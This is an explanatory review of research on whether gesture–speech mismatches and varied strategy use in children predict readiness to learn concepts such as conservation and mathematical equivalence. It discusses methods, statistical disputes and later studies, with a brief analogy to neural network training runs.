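# Variability and gesture–speech mismatch as signs of readiness to learn

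## What a sign of readiness is and how it is measured

Among children who fail a test of a concept, some learn it from a short lesson and others learn nothing. Developmental psychologists have looked for behaviour before the lesson that predicts which children will learn. One candidate is inconsistency. A child close to understanding a concept may switch between ways of solving the same kind of problem, or explain an answer one way in words and another way in gestures. Researchers have asked a related question about neural networks, whose performance sometimes jumps after a long period of training with little improvement.

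*Gestures can help children learn mathematics* (Seccia and Goldin-Meadow, 2024) describes one such child. An adult lays out two rows with equal numbers of checkers, spreads one row out, and asks whether the rows still have the same number. The child answers that the top row has more because "you moved them". While saying this, the child points to the first checker in the top row and then the first in the bottom row, then to the second in each, and so on. Pairing the checkers is a valid way to show that the rows are equal, but someone who heard only the words would conclude that the child had no grasp of the idea.

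Psychologists call this a gesture–speech mismatch: an explanation in which the hands convey a different idea from the accompanying words.

### Two tasks and their wrong answers

The checkers task tests conservation, the understanding that a quantity stays the same when its arrangement or container changes. In the liquid version, an adult pours water from a tall glass into a low, wide dish and asks whether the amount has changed. Young children often judge by one visible dimension and say that the taller or the wider container has more. A child who conserves might answer that the amount is the same because you could pour the water back.

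*Transitions in Concept Acquisition* (Goldin-Meadow, Alibali and Church, 1993) gives a matching and a mismatching explanation of the water problem, both from children aged 5 to 8. In the matching one, the child said that the dish was short and the glass tall, and marked the two heights with a palm. In the mismatching one, the child also talked about height, but held a wide C-shaped hand near the dish and a narrower one near the glass, which conveyed width. Neither height nor width alone gives the right answer, so the gesture in a mismatch does not have to be correct.

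The other main task tests mathematical equivalence, the principle that both sides of an equation have the same value. Researchers use problems such as 3 + 4 + 5 = __ + 5, usually with children aged about 8 to 11. A strategy here is any procedure a learner uses to reach an answer, right or wrong.

| Strategy | What the child does | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Add all | 3 + 4 + 5 + 5 | 17 (wrong) |
| Add to the equal sign | 3 + 4 + 5 | 12 (wrong) |
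| Grouping | 3 + 4, since there is a 5 on both sides | 7 |
| Add–subtract | 3 + 4 + 5, then take away 5 | 7 |
| Equalizer | finds the number that makes both sides come to 12 | 7 |

Children may learn the wrong strategies from their textbooks. American textbooks mostly show the equal sign with a sum on its left and a blank on its right. In *Noticing relevant problem features*, Crooks and Alibali (2013) argue that children conclude from this that the sign means "find the total" and that they should add every number they see. They point to China, where children see the sign in more varied positions and sixth graders have solved up to 98% of such problems.

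The task is well suited to studying learning. Nearly all American children of the right age fail it. In *How Children Change Their Minds*, Alibali (1999) screened 178 third and fourth graders in Chicago, and only 25 solved even one of six problems. Many children can learn to solve the problems from a brief lesson. A wrong answer also usually reveals the child's strategy, since 17 and 12 come from different procedures.

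A child's answer doesn't always reveal all of her strategies, though. Alibali describes a child who writes 12 and says she added the numbers before the equal sign, while pointing to all four numbers in the problem. Her answer and her words reflect the same strategy, and only her pointing suggests that she has another in mind.

### How researchers code a mismatch

Coders work on speech and gesture separately, because someone who has just heard a child say "I added them all" is inclined to see adding-all in the child's hands. In Alibali's study, children were filmed explaining their solutions at a blackboard. One coder listened with the picture off and assigned each spoken explanation to a strategy, looking at the screen only to work out what a phrase like "this one" referred to. A different coder watched with the sound off and assigned each gestured explanation to a strategy. An explanation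 was classified as a match if the two strategies were the same, a mismatch if they differed, and "speech alone" if the child had not gestured. Alibali also counted a mismatch when one channel conveyed a clear strategy and the other was too vague to classify. This could inflate the count a little, although only about 4% of explanations in either channel were that vague.

To check reliability, a second coder went over a random subset of the recordings. The two coders agreed on 90% of the spoken strategies, 83% of the gestured ones, and 95% of the classifications into match, mismatch and speech alone. Garber, Alibali and Goldin-Meadow (1998) likewise note that independent observers tend to interpret a gesture the same way.

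Gesture is clearly harder to code than speech, and coders disagreed on about one gestured explanation in six. They agreed more often on the classification, even though it depends on the strategy codes, probably for two reasons. Close to four in ten responses in the study had no gesture, and those are easy to classify. Also, when two coders disagree about which strategy a gesture shows, they still both classify the response as a mismatch if neither strategy is the one in the child's speech. These figures are also raw percentages, so they include chance agreement, which is more likely with three categories than with a long list of strategies.

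Researchers usually then sort the children into groups. Perry, Church and Goldin-Meadow (1992), in *Is Gesture-Speech Mismatch A General Index of Transitional Knowledge?*, call a child discordant if at least half of the child's explanations are mismatches, and concordant otherwise. A child's group can depend on whether explanations without gesture are counted. In their example, a child gives six explanations, of which two are mismatches, one is a match and three are in speech alone. Two out of six is 33%, so the child is concordant. If the count leaves out the explanations without gesture, two out of three is 67%, and the child is discordant.

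Perry and colleagues would count all six explanations, because an explanation in words alone expresses a single idea, and they expect such explanations from a child whose understanding is stable, whether it is right or wrong. The drawback is that a child who rarely gestures is classed as concordant by default, whatever he or she may be thinking. Other researchers use different thresholds. Kersey, Carrazza and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of gesture and action training on the retention of math*, classed a child as a mismatcher after a single mismatch on four problems. The child with two mismatches in six would easily have met that threshold, so studies that seem to compare the same two kinds of children may not be doing so.

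### Where the variation lies

Inconsistency can also mean different things, depending on where one looks for it.

Variability can occur across problems, as when a child adds all the numbers on one problem and stops at the equal sign on the next. This is strategy variability, the number and mix of strategies one learner uses on similar problems within a short period. Variability can also occur within a single explanation, as a gesture–speech mismatch, or between individuals. If half a class always adds all the numbers and the other half always stops at the equal sign, the teacher collects a mixture of 17s and 12s even though each child is consistent.

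A child can easily show one of these signs without another. A child who says "add to the equal sign" on all six problems, while pointing to every number each time, produces six mismatches but never changes strategy in speech or gesture. A child who alternates between two strategies, with words and hands always in step, produces no mismatches. In practice the two measures are correlated (on Alibali's pretest, the correlation between a child's number of strategies and number of mismatches was 0.75), partly because she counted strategies that appeared only in gesture. Goldin-Meadow and colleagues put most weight on what happens within a single explanation, because a mismatch shows two ideas at the same moment, whereas a child who alternates might hold only one idea at a time.

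A mixture of right and wrong answers doesn't necessarily show variability, because a child can produce it by following a single rule. Goldin-Meadow and colleagues cite Robert Siegler's work on balance scales, in which children predict which side of a beam will go down. A child who always picks the side with more weight will be right when the weights are at equal distances from the centre and often wrong when they aren't. One way to tell whether a child is using a single rule is to give the same problems twice, as A. C. Wilkinson did. Some children failed the same problems both times, which suggests one faulty rule. Others failed a different set the second time, which looks much more like switching between rules.

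### Pretest, lesson, posttest

Most studies of readiness use the same design. The researcher tests the children, gives them a lesson, and tests them again. The researcher looks for the sign of readiness in the pretest and checks whether it predicts the change between the two tests.

Alibali's sessions took about 40 minutes per child. Each child did a written test of 18 problems, then worked through and explained six more at the blackboard. Any child who solved one of those six correctly left the study. Alibali randomly assigned the others to five groups, whose treatment ranged from no feedback to direct teaching of the grouping procedure. The children then worked on six new problems at the blackboard and took another written test.

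Random assignment allows a fair comparison between lessons, but experimenters cannot assign children to be discordant or concordant. The two groups may therefore differ in other ways that matter for learning.

The posttest also has to detect shallow learning. A child who has only learned to add the first two numbers will solve 3 + 4 + 5 = __ + 5 correctly, but will answer 12 instead of 16 on 7 + 5 + 8 = __ + 4. Alibali's written test included problems like the second, in which no number appears on both sides of the equal sign. Kersey and colleagues retested the children the next day and four weeks later to see whether the learning had lasted.

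### Brainerd's objection

Researchers used this design to study conservation well before anyone coded gestures. They gave children a set of conservation problems and called those who solved none "nonconservers" and those who solved some "transitional", meaning they were moving from one stable understanding to another. After training, more of the transitional children than of the nonconservers reached full conservation, and many researchers took this as proof that the transitional children had been readier to learn.

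In 1977 the psychologist Charles Brainerd pointed out that the transitional children had also known more to begin with. Suppose one child goes from four right to six on an eight-question test after a lesson, and another goes from none to two. The lesson helped both equally, but only the first child now looks close to mastery. A high correlation between pretest and posttest doesn't show that the children who knew more learned more, because scores on any reliable test will correlate even if nobody teaches the children in between.

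Brainerd then compared average gains in the published experiments. According to Norton's (1980) master's thesis, *Task Orders and Stages of Development in Conservation Training*, transitional children gained more in 5 comparisons and nonconservers gained more in 12. The differences were small, and the original reports contained too little information for significance tests. On this evidence, transitional children seemed readier to learn mostly because they started ahead.

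Two rules follow for anyone proposing a sign of readiness:

- Measure how much a child gains, and not the level the child reaches.
- Do not use the same test to pick out the ready children and to measure what they learned.

The rule about separate tests guards against both circularity and noise. Some children are placed in the low group because they had a bad day at the pretest, and they will tend to score better the next time without having learned anything.

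This noise makes the low group look better, so Brainerd's own comparison may have understated any real difference in readiness. The top of the scale may have had the same effect, because a child who starts with six out of eight can gain only two. Whether more advanced children seem "readier" can also depend on how gain is measured. Norton trained kindergarten and first-grade children on a length task and found that those who already conserved a little were more likely to improve, but the average size of the improvement did not differ between the two groups.

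The original mismatch studies follow Brainerd's rules fairly well. In the equivalence study that Perry, Church and Goldin-Meadow published in 1988, every child scored zero on the pretest, so the posttest score equalled the gain. The study took the sign of readiness from the children's explanations and measured learning by their correct answers. Church and Goldin-Meadow's 1986 conservation study follows the rules less well. It counted children as having learned if they gave a new correct reason in speech, and speech is also part of how a mismatch is identified. Goldin-Meadow and colleagues concede this overlap, but add that Church later reanalysed the data using only the children's judgements of whether the quantities were the same and found the same outcome.

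Children who all score zero will differ in age and general mathematical ability. In the 1988 study, discordance still helped to predict success in a regression that controlled for age, grade and mathematical ability.

A regression on those variables can't settle a harder version of the worry. A child who writes 17 but points to exactly the two numbers that need adding scores zero, yet arguably knows something already. If that child then does well, the lesson may have brought out knowledge that the written test was too crude to detect, which would be another form of Brainerd's head start. The clearest cases for readiness are therefore mismatches in which speech and gesture are both wrong.

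### Seeds and checkpoints

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Training starts these numbers at random values and changes them little by little to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices, such as the starting values and the order of the examples, so runs that differ only in seed differ only by chance. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at one point in its training. By testing successive checkpoints, researchers can tell whether an ability grew steadily or came from a sudden capability gain, in which accuracy stays low for a long time and then shoots up. Runs from different seeds are roughly like different children in a class, and the checkpoints of one run are like one child on successive days. Disagreement between seeds is therefore variation between individuals,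 and it can be high even if each network is entirely consistent.

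## Prediction studies: do mismatches before a lesson show who will learn from it?

In Siegler's 1976 balance-scale study, many 5-year-olds and 8-year-olds followed the same faulty rule of going by weight alone. After instruction, the 8-year-olds were more likely to adopt a better rule. Siegler had noticed that the older children moved their heads as if checking how far the weights were from the centre. A further test confirmed that they had taken in the distances, while the 5-year-olds had taken in only the weights. Goldin-Meadow and colleagues conclude that the older children were already considering a second idea, even though it never showed in their answers.

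Siegler's two groups were also three years apart in age, and that difference alone could explain the result. Studies of gesture and speech try to make a closer comparison by looking at children in one age group who have not yet grasped the concept.

### The two original studies

Church and Goldin-Meadow (1986) gave children aged 5 to 8 conservation tasks and asked them to explain their judgements. The children produced between zero and six mismatches in six explanations, and 46% of them counted as discordant. After instruction in conservation, discordant children were more likely than concordant ones to give a new correct reason, and to improve their judgements and keep that improvement until a follow-up test.

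Because these children already differed before the lesson, Church (1987) used a regression to predict learning from discordance, age, the number of correct judgements on the pretest, and the number of correct reasons the child had already given. Discordance still helped to predict who learned.

Perry, Church and Goldin-Meadow (1988) had a cleaner starting point because all 37 children, aged 9 and 10, had scored zero on the pretest. The researchers taught them the principle of mathematical equivalence, then gave them a posttest of addition problems like those on the pretest and a generalization test that used multiplication. A child who had only memorised a routine for the addition problems would probably fail the generalization test. Children had to succeed on both tests to count as having learned the concept.

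Eight of the 13 discordant children succeeded (62%), compared with 6 of the 24 concordant children (25%). If discordance were unrelated to learning, about 5 of the 13 would be expected to succeed. A chi-squared test, which measures how far counts depart from those expected, gave a value of 4.79 (p = .03), so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about three times in a hundred.

The difference between the groups is large, but it rests on very few children. If one fewer discordant child had succeeded, the same test would have given p = .08. Predicting learning from discordance would also have misclassified quite a few children. Five of the 13 discordant children did not learn the concept from the lesson, and 6 of the 14 children who did learn it were concordant.

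### A failure with adolescents

Stone, Webb and Mahootian (1991) tried to extend the result to 15-year-olds. They used a version of Inhelder and Piaget's bending-rods task, in which the learner must find out what makes a rod bend. A good test compares two rods that differ in only one property. If the rods differ in both length and thickness, the test is confounded, because either property could explain why one bends more.

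The adolescents gestured readily, and coders could interpret their gestures reliably with the sound off. Mismatches were about as common as in the younger children, so a lack of mismatches to measure does not explain why the study failed.

Stone and colleagues grouped the adolescents by how they did on the task before and after a training activity. "Spontaneous users" did well both times, "nonusers" did badly both times, and "transitional" adolescents did well only after the training. If mismatch is a sign of readiness, the transitional group should have produced the most mismatches before the training, but the groups did not differ significantly. Even the spontaneous users, who had mastered the method before the study, produced mismatches on 32.4% of the tests that they explained with both speech and gesture.

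Perry and colleagues replied in 1992, objecting to how Stone's team had counted mismatches, the lesson it had used, and one of its comparisons.

The objection about counting is that Stone's team left out every response in which the adolescent did not gesture or made only rhythmic movements with no content. The spontaneous users gave the most responses of this kind. Including these responses would lower the spontaneous users' mismatch rate and might put it significantly below the transitional group's, as the theory predicts.

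A recount would not help test readiness to learn. That test requires comparing transitional adolescents with nonusers, since both groups failed at first and only one of them learned. Perry and colleagues acknowledge that these two groups gave about the same number of responses without gesture, so a recount would probably not separate them. At best, it would show that mismatches become rarer once someone has mastered a task.

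The disputed comparison was between discordant and concordant adolescents' judgements of whether a test was confounded. Stone's concordant group contained both spontaneous users and nonusers. Perry and colleagues point out that the users are consistent because they understand the task and the nonusers because they don't, so an average over the two means very little. This seems right, but the main null result remains. When Perry and colleagues excluded the spontaneous users, 53% of the discordant adolescents succeeded after training, against 44% of the concordant ones. The difference is in the predicted direction but is not significant.

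### Recounting the children of 1988

In their reply to critics, Perry and colleagues then applied the critics' method to their own data, and the effect disappeared there as well.

The table below gives their two counts and two more that show what happened to the effect. They report p values for the original count and for Stone's, and note that the comparison in the last row is not significant. The remaining p values come from running the same chi-squared test on the counts.

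| How the children are sorted | Discordant children who succeeded | Concordant children who succeeded | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All explanations count (the original method) | 8 of 13 (62%) | 6 of 24 (25%) | .03 |
| Original method, without the seven children who never gestured | 8 of 13 (62%) | 6 of 17 (35%) | .15 |
| Only explanations with gesture count (Stone's method) | 9 of 17 (53%) | 5 of 13 (38%) | .43 |
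| Stone's method, with the seven put back as concordant | 9 of 17 (53%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | .08 |

Stone's method covers 30 children instead of 37, because seven never gestured and so have no explanations left to count. There are 14 successes under both methods (8 + 6 and 9 + 5), so none of the seven can have succeeded. The original analysis included all seven in the concordant group, which lowered that group's success rate.

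The method also moves four children from the concordant group to the discordant group, and only one of them succeeded. These four had gestured on some problems but not on others. No child moves from discordant to concordant, because leaving speech-only explanations out of the denominator cannot lower a child's share of mismatches.

The original gap between the groups was 37 percentage points. Removing the seven who never gestured cuts it to 26, and reclassifying the four cuts it to 14. More than half of the gap therefore depends on how one treats explanations without gesture.

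With Stone's method, the 30 children who gestured are too few to show whether there is an effect. There were 17 children in one group and 13 in the other, so a gap of 14 points is compatible with anything from a true advantage of about 50 points for discordant children to a disadvantage of about 20.

The recount separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The 1988 study supports the first, that children who often express two ideas in an explanation learn more than children who mostly express one. It does not establish the second, that among children who gesture, those whose gestures don't match their words learn more than those whose gestures do. People usually have the second claim in mind when they hear that mismatch predicts learning.

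Perry and colleagues also compared how often the children who later succeeded and those who did not had produced mismatches on the pretest. The children who later succeeded had produced mismatches in 42% of all their explanations, and the others in 25%. The reply reports this difference as significant at the .05 level (t = 1.71 with 35 degrees of freedom), but it is significant only on a one-tailed test, which considers only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give a p value of about .10. Under Stone's method, the two figures are 50% and 46%.

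### Should silence of the hands count?

Perry and colleagues treat an explanation in words alone as a sign of stable understanding because, in their theory, a child in transition has two ideas about a concept active at the same time. They add that nearly any theory in which internal conflict drives development needs something similar, because a child can't notice a conflict between two ideas without considering both. On this view, leaving out the explanations in words alone makes children look more discordant than they are. They note that Stone's team classed 53% of its sample as discordant, compared with 35% in the 1988 study.

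The 1988 analysis had already counted all explanations, so they did not invent the rule to rescue a failed prediction. But the theoretical defence of the rule came only after Stone's null result.

An explanation without gesture is weak evidence that a child has only one idea, because the coder has no gestures to check for a second.

Children may also keep their hands still because they are shy with the experimenter, bored, or not trying very hard to explain, any of which could hold back their learning anyway. In the 1988 data, whether a child gestured at all predicted learning about as well as mismatch did. Fourteen of the 30 children who gestured succeeded, compared with none of the seven who did not gesture (exact test, p = .03). Nobody set out to test this, and seven children are very few, but a difference in engagement alone could produce the same pattern.

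In the 1988 study, children produced mismatches when they explained equivalence, which they had not mastered, but tended not to when they explained conservation, which they had. Goldin-Meadow and colleagues infer that discordance reflects a child's grasp of a particular concept. The finding counts against the idea that discordance is just a lively way of talking. This evidence is good for children who gesture but weaker for those who never do, and a later study could quite easily report them as a third group.

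### Teaching a principle or a procedure

The objection is that Stone's lesson may have been the wrong kind. Perry and colleagues expect discordant children to have an advantage only when the teaching can change how a child understands the concept, and they think that learning a routine by rote does not do this.

Their evidence comes from Perry's doctoral research, in which she taught children a procedure for solving the addition problems. Discordant and concordant children then progressed about equally on the addition posttest (p = .36), and neither group made any real progress on the multiplication test (p = .24). In the 1988 study, teaching the principle had led some children to succeed on the multiplication test, and more discordant than concordant children did so.

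The result on the multiplication test means little, because hardly anyone learned and so no sign could have picked out the learners. The addition posttest is more informative, because children did learn to solve those problems from the procedure lesson. The discordant children had no reliable advantage on it. A teacher who only wanted the class to get this type of problem right would have gained little from watching for mismatches, at least with this lesson.

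Even so, a significant difference between the two groups after one lesson but not after another does not prove that the size of the difference depended on the lesson. That would require a direct test, which would have little chance of detecting such an effect with samples of this size.

The argument also risks making the theory impossible to refute, if every lesson that fails to favour discordant children is judged to have been the wrong kind. Perry and colleagues avoid this by defining a suitable lesson without reference to mismatch, as one that leads to success on a different kind of problem.

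It is unclear whether Stone's lesson meets that criterion. The adolescents had to decide which of two pairs of rods, one confounded and one not, would better show what makes a rod bend. Day and Stone (1982) had tried several lessons on this skill and found that learners could apply it to a task with pendulums. However, they did not report the pendulum results separately for each lesson, and they had not tested the learners on pendulums beforehand. Perry and colleagues can fairly say that nobody had shown the lesson to work at a deeper level, though they had not shown that it failed to.

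Later results with equivalence problems are also mixed. Alibali's 1999 study, which compared several lessons, did not replicate the finding that mismatches before a lesson predict who will learn from it. The next section describes its results.

### Balance beams

The narrower claim, about children who do gesture, still needed testing after this dispute. Pine, Lufkin and Messer came close to testing it in *More gestures than answers* (2004), working in a different laboratory with a different task.

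The researchers went back to videotapes of an experiment that two of them had already published. In the experiment, 140 children aged 5 to 9, from two schools in Hertfordshire, tried to balance eight wooden beams on a narrow support. Four balanced at the midpoint, and the other four were heavier at one end and balanced only off-centre. Many children of 6 or 7 believe that everything balances in the middle, and when a lopsided beam tips off, they may say it can't be balanced.

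Pine and colleagues learned which gestures usually go with which ideas from 41 children who could already balance both kinds of beam and explain how weight and distance make up for each other. To show weight, a child closes the fingers, points them downwards and moves the hand up and down over one end of the beam. To show distance, the child sweeps a hand from the support to the end, and to show the middle, the child points to it. The researchers then coded the speech and gestures of the other 99 children separately. A child who said that a beam balanced "because it is in the middle" while making the weight gesture produced a mismatch.

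Children counted as discordant if they produced at least one mismatch, and 36 did. Between the pretest and the posttest, an adult showed each child how to balance two beams. Some children were randomly assigned to only watch, and others to watch and try to explain what they saw.

Twenty-eight of the 36 discordant children (78%) improved, compared with 32 of the 63 concordant children (51%), χ² = 6.98, p < .01.

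The three children who never gestured, all in the concordant group, cannot explain this result. Even if none of them improved, leaving them out would still mean that 28 of 36 discordant children improved, against 32 of 60 concordant children (p = .02). This makes the study better evidence than the 1988 one that disagreement between hands and words matters, and not merely the presence of gesture. However, the low threshold may have put more of the talkative children in the discordant group, since a child who talks and gestures a lot has more chances to produce at least one mismatch.

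"Improved" here means that a child moved up a scale of levels based on Annette Karmiloff-Smith's theory, in which children can do a task before they can explain it. At the lowest level, children balance both kinds of beam but can't say how. Two levels higher, they insist on balancing every beam at its middle, so they fail with the lopsided ones. A child could therefore improve on this scale while balancing fewer beams. The levels also depend partly on what children say, which creates the same overlap as in the 1986 conservation study.

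For these reasons, the researchers' other measure, the number of lopsided beams a child balanced, is useful. Discordant and concordant children differed on it overall (F = 4.75), but that comparison averages the two tests, so the groups could also have differed because one was better from the start. An interaction (F = 4.59, p < .05) is more relevant to learning because it indicates that how much children gained from each lesson depended on whether they were discordant.

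When improvement was measured in levels, the gap between the groups looked wider after the weaker lesson. Among children who only watched, 72% of the discordant children and 41% of the concordant children improved, a significant difference. Among those who also explained, 83% and 62% improved, and the difference was not significant. Pine and colleagues suggest that discordant children can make use of even a poor lesson, while concordant children need a good one. But their direct test found no evidence that the gap changed with the lesson (likelihood-ratio chi-squared = 0.04), so on this measure it is safer to conclude that mismatch predicted improvement about equally well in both conditions.

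Mismatches occurred at every level of the scale, and there was no reliable association between level and discordance. The researchers had also expected discordant children to cluster at the levels that the scale labels as transitions. The result fits poorly with the theory behind the scale, but it makes it less likely that the discordant children simply began ahead.

Mismatch raised the odds that a child would improve, but children who did not mismatch could also be ready to learn. Seccia and Goldin-Meadow recommend that teachers use gesture as a reliable guide to what a student knows when shaping their instruction. However, a teacher who used mismatch to decide which children should see the balance demonstration would have left out 32 of the 60 children who benefited.

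Teachers may also contribute to the link between mismatches and learning. Seccia and Goldin-Meadow describe a study in which eight teachers watched children explain equivalence problems and then taught them one at a time. The teachers used a wider range of strategies with children who had produced mismatches. In ordinary teaching, such children might therefore learn more because they are taught differently. That probably doesn't explain the balance result, because every child in a given condition watched the same demonstration.

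### Signing children

In all of these studies, children express one idea with their voice and the other with their hands. Researchers can test whether this separation matters by studying deaf children who sign, because these children use their hands for both language and gesture.

Goldin-Meadow, Shield and colleagues (2012), in *The gestures ASL signers use tell us when they are ready to learn math*, asked 40 deaf children who used American Sign Language to explain their solutions to math problems, then taught them how to solve the problems. The children were 9 to 12 years old and the topic was mathematical equivalence, according to VL2's *The Importance of Gesture in Child Development*, a research brief from Gallaudet University. UChicago News' *Deaf children's gesture mismatches provide clues to learning moments* reports that the children whose gestures conveyed different ideas from their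 signs were the ones ready to learn.

If this is right, a mismatch can occur within a single channel, and seems to depend on the child expressing one idea in the fixed vocabulary of a language and another in movements made up on the spot. Goldin-Meadow suggests in the UChicago News article that the contrast between the two ideas may prompt a student to look for new information in the lesson. The study didn't test this, since it only observed which children produced mismatches. Coding is also harder with signers, because coders can't remove the signs from a video and watch only the gestures.

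### Number words

In younger children's mismatches, the gesture can contradict the word. Gibson and colleagues (2019), in *Number gestures predict learning of number words*, studied children who looked at two objects, called them "three", and held up two fingers. The word and the gesture can't both be right, unlike when a child talks about the height of a glass while showing its width.

Children learn the meanings of the first few number words slowly and in order. A child who can recite the numbers up to ten may still understand "one" for months before understanding "two". To find a child's level, an experimenter asks for different numbers of toy fish and notes the highest that the child hands over reliably. The 47 children in this study were about 4 years old on average. Some understood only "one", and the rest only "one" and "two".

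The children also labelled pictures of small sets. Of the 47 children, 23 produced at least one mismatch on the two numbers just above their level, and the researchers classed them as mismatching children. The researchers then randomly assigned all the children to one of two lessons, spread over four sessions. In the plainer lesson, children counted dots and beads while the experimenter pointed to each one. In the richer lesson, they also counted, and the experimenter named the size of each set and laid it beside a neighbouring set for comparison.

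Sixteen children moved up at least one level. Mismatch predicted learning after the richer lesson but not after plain counting. The richer lesson worked better than plain counting for children who had produced mismatches, with no detectable difference between the lessons for the others. The analysis controlled for how high each child could count.

After the richer lesson, the odds of moving up were about 14 times as high for mismatching children as for the others. This estimate is very imprecise because only 22 children had the lesson, and its 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to more than 130. The test of whether the link between mismatching and moving up differed between the two lessons gave p = .0495, just under the usual .05 threshold. Three children dropped a level between the tests, so some of the 16 who moved up may have done so because of ordinary fluctuation in the measure.

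The comparison group has the same weakness as the one in the 1988 study. It combines children whose fingers matched their words with children who did not use their fingers while speaking.

These results fit what Perry's team had argued about the role of the lesson, since mismatch predicted learning only where the teaching went beyond a routine. They fit less well with the balance study, where mismatch predicted improvement even after children had only watched a demonstration. This may be partly because the lessons differed in how likely children were to succeed after them. A sign of readiness can predict who will learn only if some children learn and others don't. Half of the children in the balance study improved after the weaker lesson, but almost nobody passed the multiplication test after the procedure lesson, so there was little room for a difference to appear.

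The number study again raises the worry that mismatches may be a sign of what children already know rather than of readiness to learn. Of the 23 mismatching children, 20 held up the correct number of fingers at least once while saying the wrong word. A child who does this can already match a quantity, but the fish task doesn't measure that ability because it depends on understanding the spoken number. The richer lesson repeatedly paired the right word with a set of the right size, so it may have taught many of these children the word for a quantity they could already show with their fingers.

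## Repeated observation: how strategy use varies before and during change

A pretest records a child's behaviour on one occasion, so it can't show whether the child has recently become less consistent or has always switched between strategies. To find out, researchers observe the same child many times while the child is learning, which psychologists call the microgenetic method. In *The microgenetic method*, Siegler and Crowley (1991) give it three features: observing each child throughout the period of change, observing often relative to the speed of the change, and analysing behaviour trial by trial. The method is slow and expensive, but it can reveal strategies that children use only briefly before adopting better ones.

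Records of this kind bear on whether a child's strategies are unusually varied during a change, and whether varied strategies beforehand predict that a change will come. These claims are easily confused, but the first could be true and the second false, for example if children's strategies became more varied only after they had started using the new one.

### A new way to add

A young child adding 3 and 5 may count out three fingers, then five more, then all eight. A quicker way, the min strategy, is to start from the larger number and count "6, 7, 8". In a study Siegler and Jenkins published in 1989, preschoolers practised addition over 30 sessions. By going through the record trial by trial, the researchers could identify when a child first used a new strategy.

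Children who had used more strategies before discovering the min strategy (counting up from the larger number) discovered it sooner, according to Stokes, Lai and colleagues (2008), in *Effects of Practice on Variability, Effects of Variability on Transfer*. This supports the second claim, though only as a comparison between children. Stokes and colleagues also argue that people have habitual levels of variability. In their example, a child starts the school year switching between guessing, remembering the answer and counting everything, and ends it still switching between three strategies, but with guessing replaced by the better min strategy.

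If using varied strategies is a habit, it may identify children who learn quickly without showing when they will learn. To show when, variety would have to rise in the same child shortly before the discovery. Stokes and colleagues say that children become more variable for a time when they acquire new strategies and then return to their earlier level, but this rise comes during acquisition rather than before it, so it is evidence for the first claim.

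The preschoolers were not stuck when they discovered new strategies, and Siegler and Jenkins concluded that children did not need to fail with their old ones first. Siegler (2006), in *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights*, reports that the children discovered a variety of valid ways to add but no invalid ones. On equivalence problems, by contrast, most of children's initial strategies give wrong answers.

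Siegler found a similar link between variety and learning in a 1995 study of number conservation, the concept behind the checkers task. Children whose reasoning varied more at the pretest tended to learn more. This finding is also based on comparing different children, and it needs the check that Brainerd asked for, because a child who gives many different reasons is more likely to have a correct one among them already.

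Bower reported in *Learning in Waves*, an article in *Science News*, that by 2001 Siegler saw four consistent findings in about 50 microgenetic studies. One was that children who come up with several strategies, even wrong ones, frequently learn more than children who produce one or two, even if those are correct.

### A shortcut that showed first in solution times

The most detailed record of a discovery is in Siegler and Stern's *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries* (1998). They gave German second graders problems such as 18 + 5 − 5. A child can solve this problem by adding and then subtracting, or by noticing that the fives cancel and the answer is 18.

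Siegler and Stern tested 39 children, kept the 31 who did not use the shortcut in the first session, and randomly assigned them to two groups. The children came once a week, for eight sessions in all. In four of the sessions, one group received only problems that the shortcut solves, while the other received equal numbers of these and problems such as 18 + 5 − 7, which require calculation.

After each problem, the experimenter asked how the child had solved it. Solution time was a second measure. If a child answered within four seconds, showed no sign of calculating, and said she hadn't added or subtracted, Siegler and Stern classified her strategy as a shortcut. If she answered just as fast, with no sign of calculating, but said she had worked the sum out, they classified it as an "unconscious shortcut", because children of this age could not calculate that quickly.

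Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut unconsciously before they reported using it. In the group that received only shortcut problems, children used it unconsciously on 80% of the three trials just before their first report, compared with 9% of trials in the experiment as a whole. The 9% is an imperfect baseline because it includes trials after the first report, when most children were reporting the shortcut. Trials from well before the first report would make a fairer comparison.

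The insight may not have been unconscious. A child who has been praised for years for working out sums might think calculating was the expected answer, and say she had done it even if she knew she hadn't. Siegler and Stern can't easily rule this out. They can rule out that the children lacked the words to describe the shortcut, since 80% of those who received only shortcut problems described it within five trials of first using it.

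In either case, the sign resembles a gesture–speech mismatch, but with solution times in place of gestures. Children's solution times reflect one strategy while their words describe another. However, their strategies were not especially varied at that point, as most children used the unconscious shortcut repeatedly on the last few trials before the reported discovery.

The sign also has a very short lead time (the interval between a warning sign and the event it predicts). The child is already using the new strategy when the sign appears, so it detects a change that has begun. Solution times gave little warning of the unconscious shortcut. They averaged 12 seconds over the three trials before a child first used it and under 3 seconds on the trial when she did. The shortcut was defined as taking less than 4 seconds, but that definition did not require the earlier times to be so high. Before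 the shortcut, most children moved from full calculation to an intermediate step, in which they added the first two numbers and then undid the addition without explicitly subtracting.

The study also provides little evidence about false alarms, in which a learner shows the sign but the predicted change never comes. Almost every child in both groups eventually discovered the shortcut, so few could have shown the sign without later making the change.

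Strategy use did vary after the discovery. Children used the shortcut steadily for the rest of the session in which they first reported it, but a week later fewer than 35% used it on any of the first four problems. Most had gone back to calculating. By the end of that session, more than 90% were using the shortcut again. Siegler notes that children kept using slower strategies even after discovering it. This is good evidence that children mix strategies during a change, but much of the mixing here came too late to predict the discovery.

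### Few strategies, then many, then few

Several researchers have proposed that children's strategy use changes in a cycle. A child begins with few strategies, adds new ones while keeping the old, and then drops the old ones. Alibali describes this as an expansion of the child's repertoire followed by a contraction. Any child who learns a new strategy before dropping an old one will have more strategies for a time, so the cycle is informative only if this mixed period lasts long enough to observe and most children pass through it.

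In *Modelling Learning Using Evidence from Speech and Gesture*, Alibali and Goldin-Meadow (1993) propose an account of how children learn mathematical equivalence. A child starts with wrong strategies that she can express in both speech and gesture. She then acquires correct strategies that she can express only in gesture, and finally she finds words for them. On this account, her speech and gesture should be concordant and wrong at first, then discordant, and then concordant and right.

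Goldin-Meadow and colleagues observed fourth graders through a pretest and a period of instruction. The children solved and explained six problems at each of three points. The researchers report that the children moved through the three states in the predicted order as they acquired the concept. This is direct evidence that discordance can be a stage in learning, because the study followed the same children over time instead of comparing different children at one moment.

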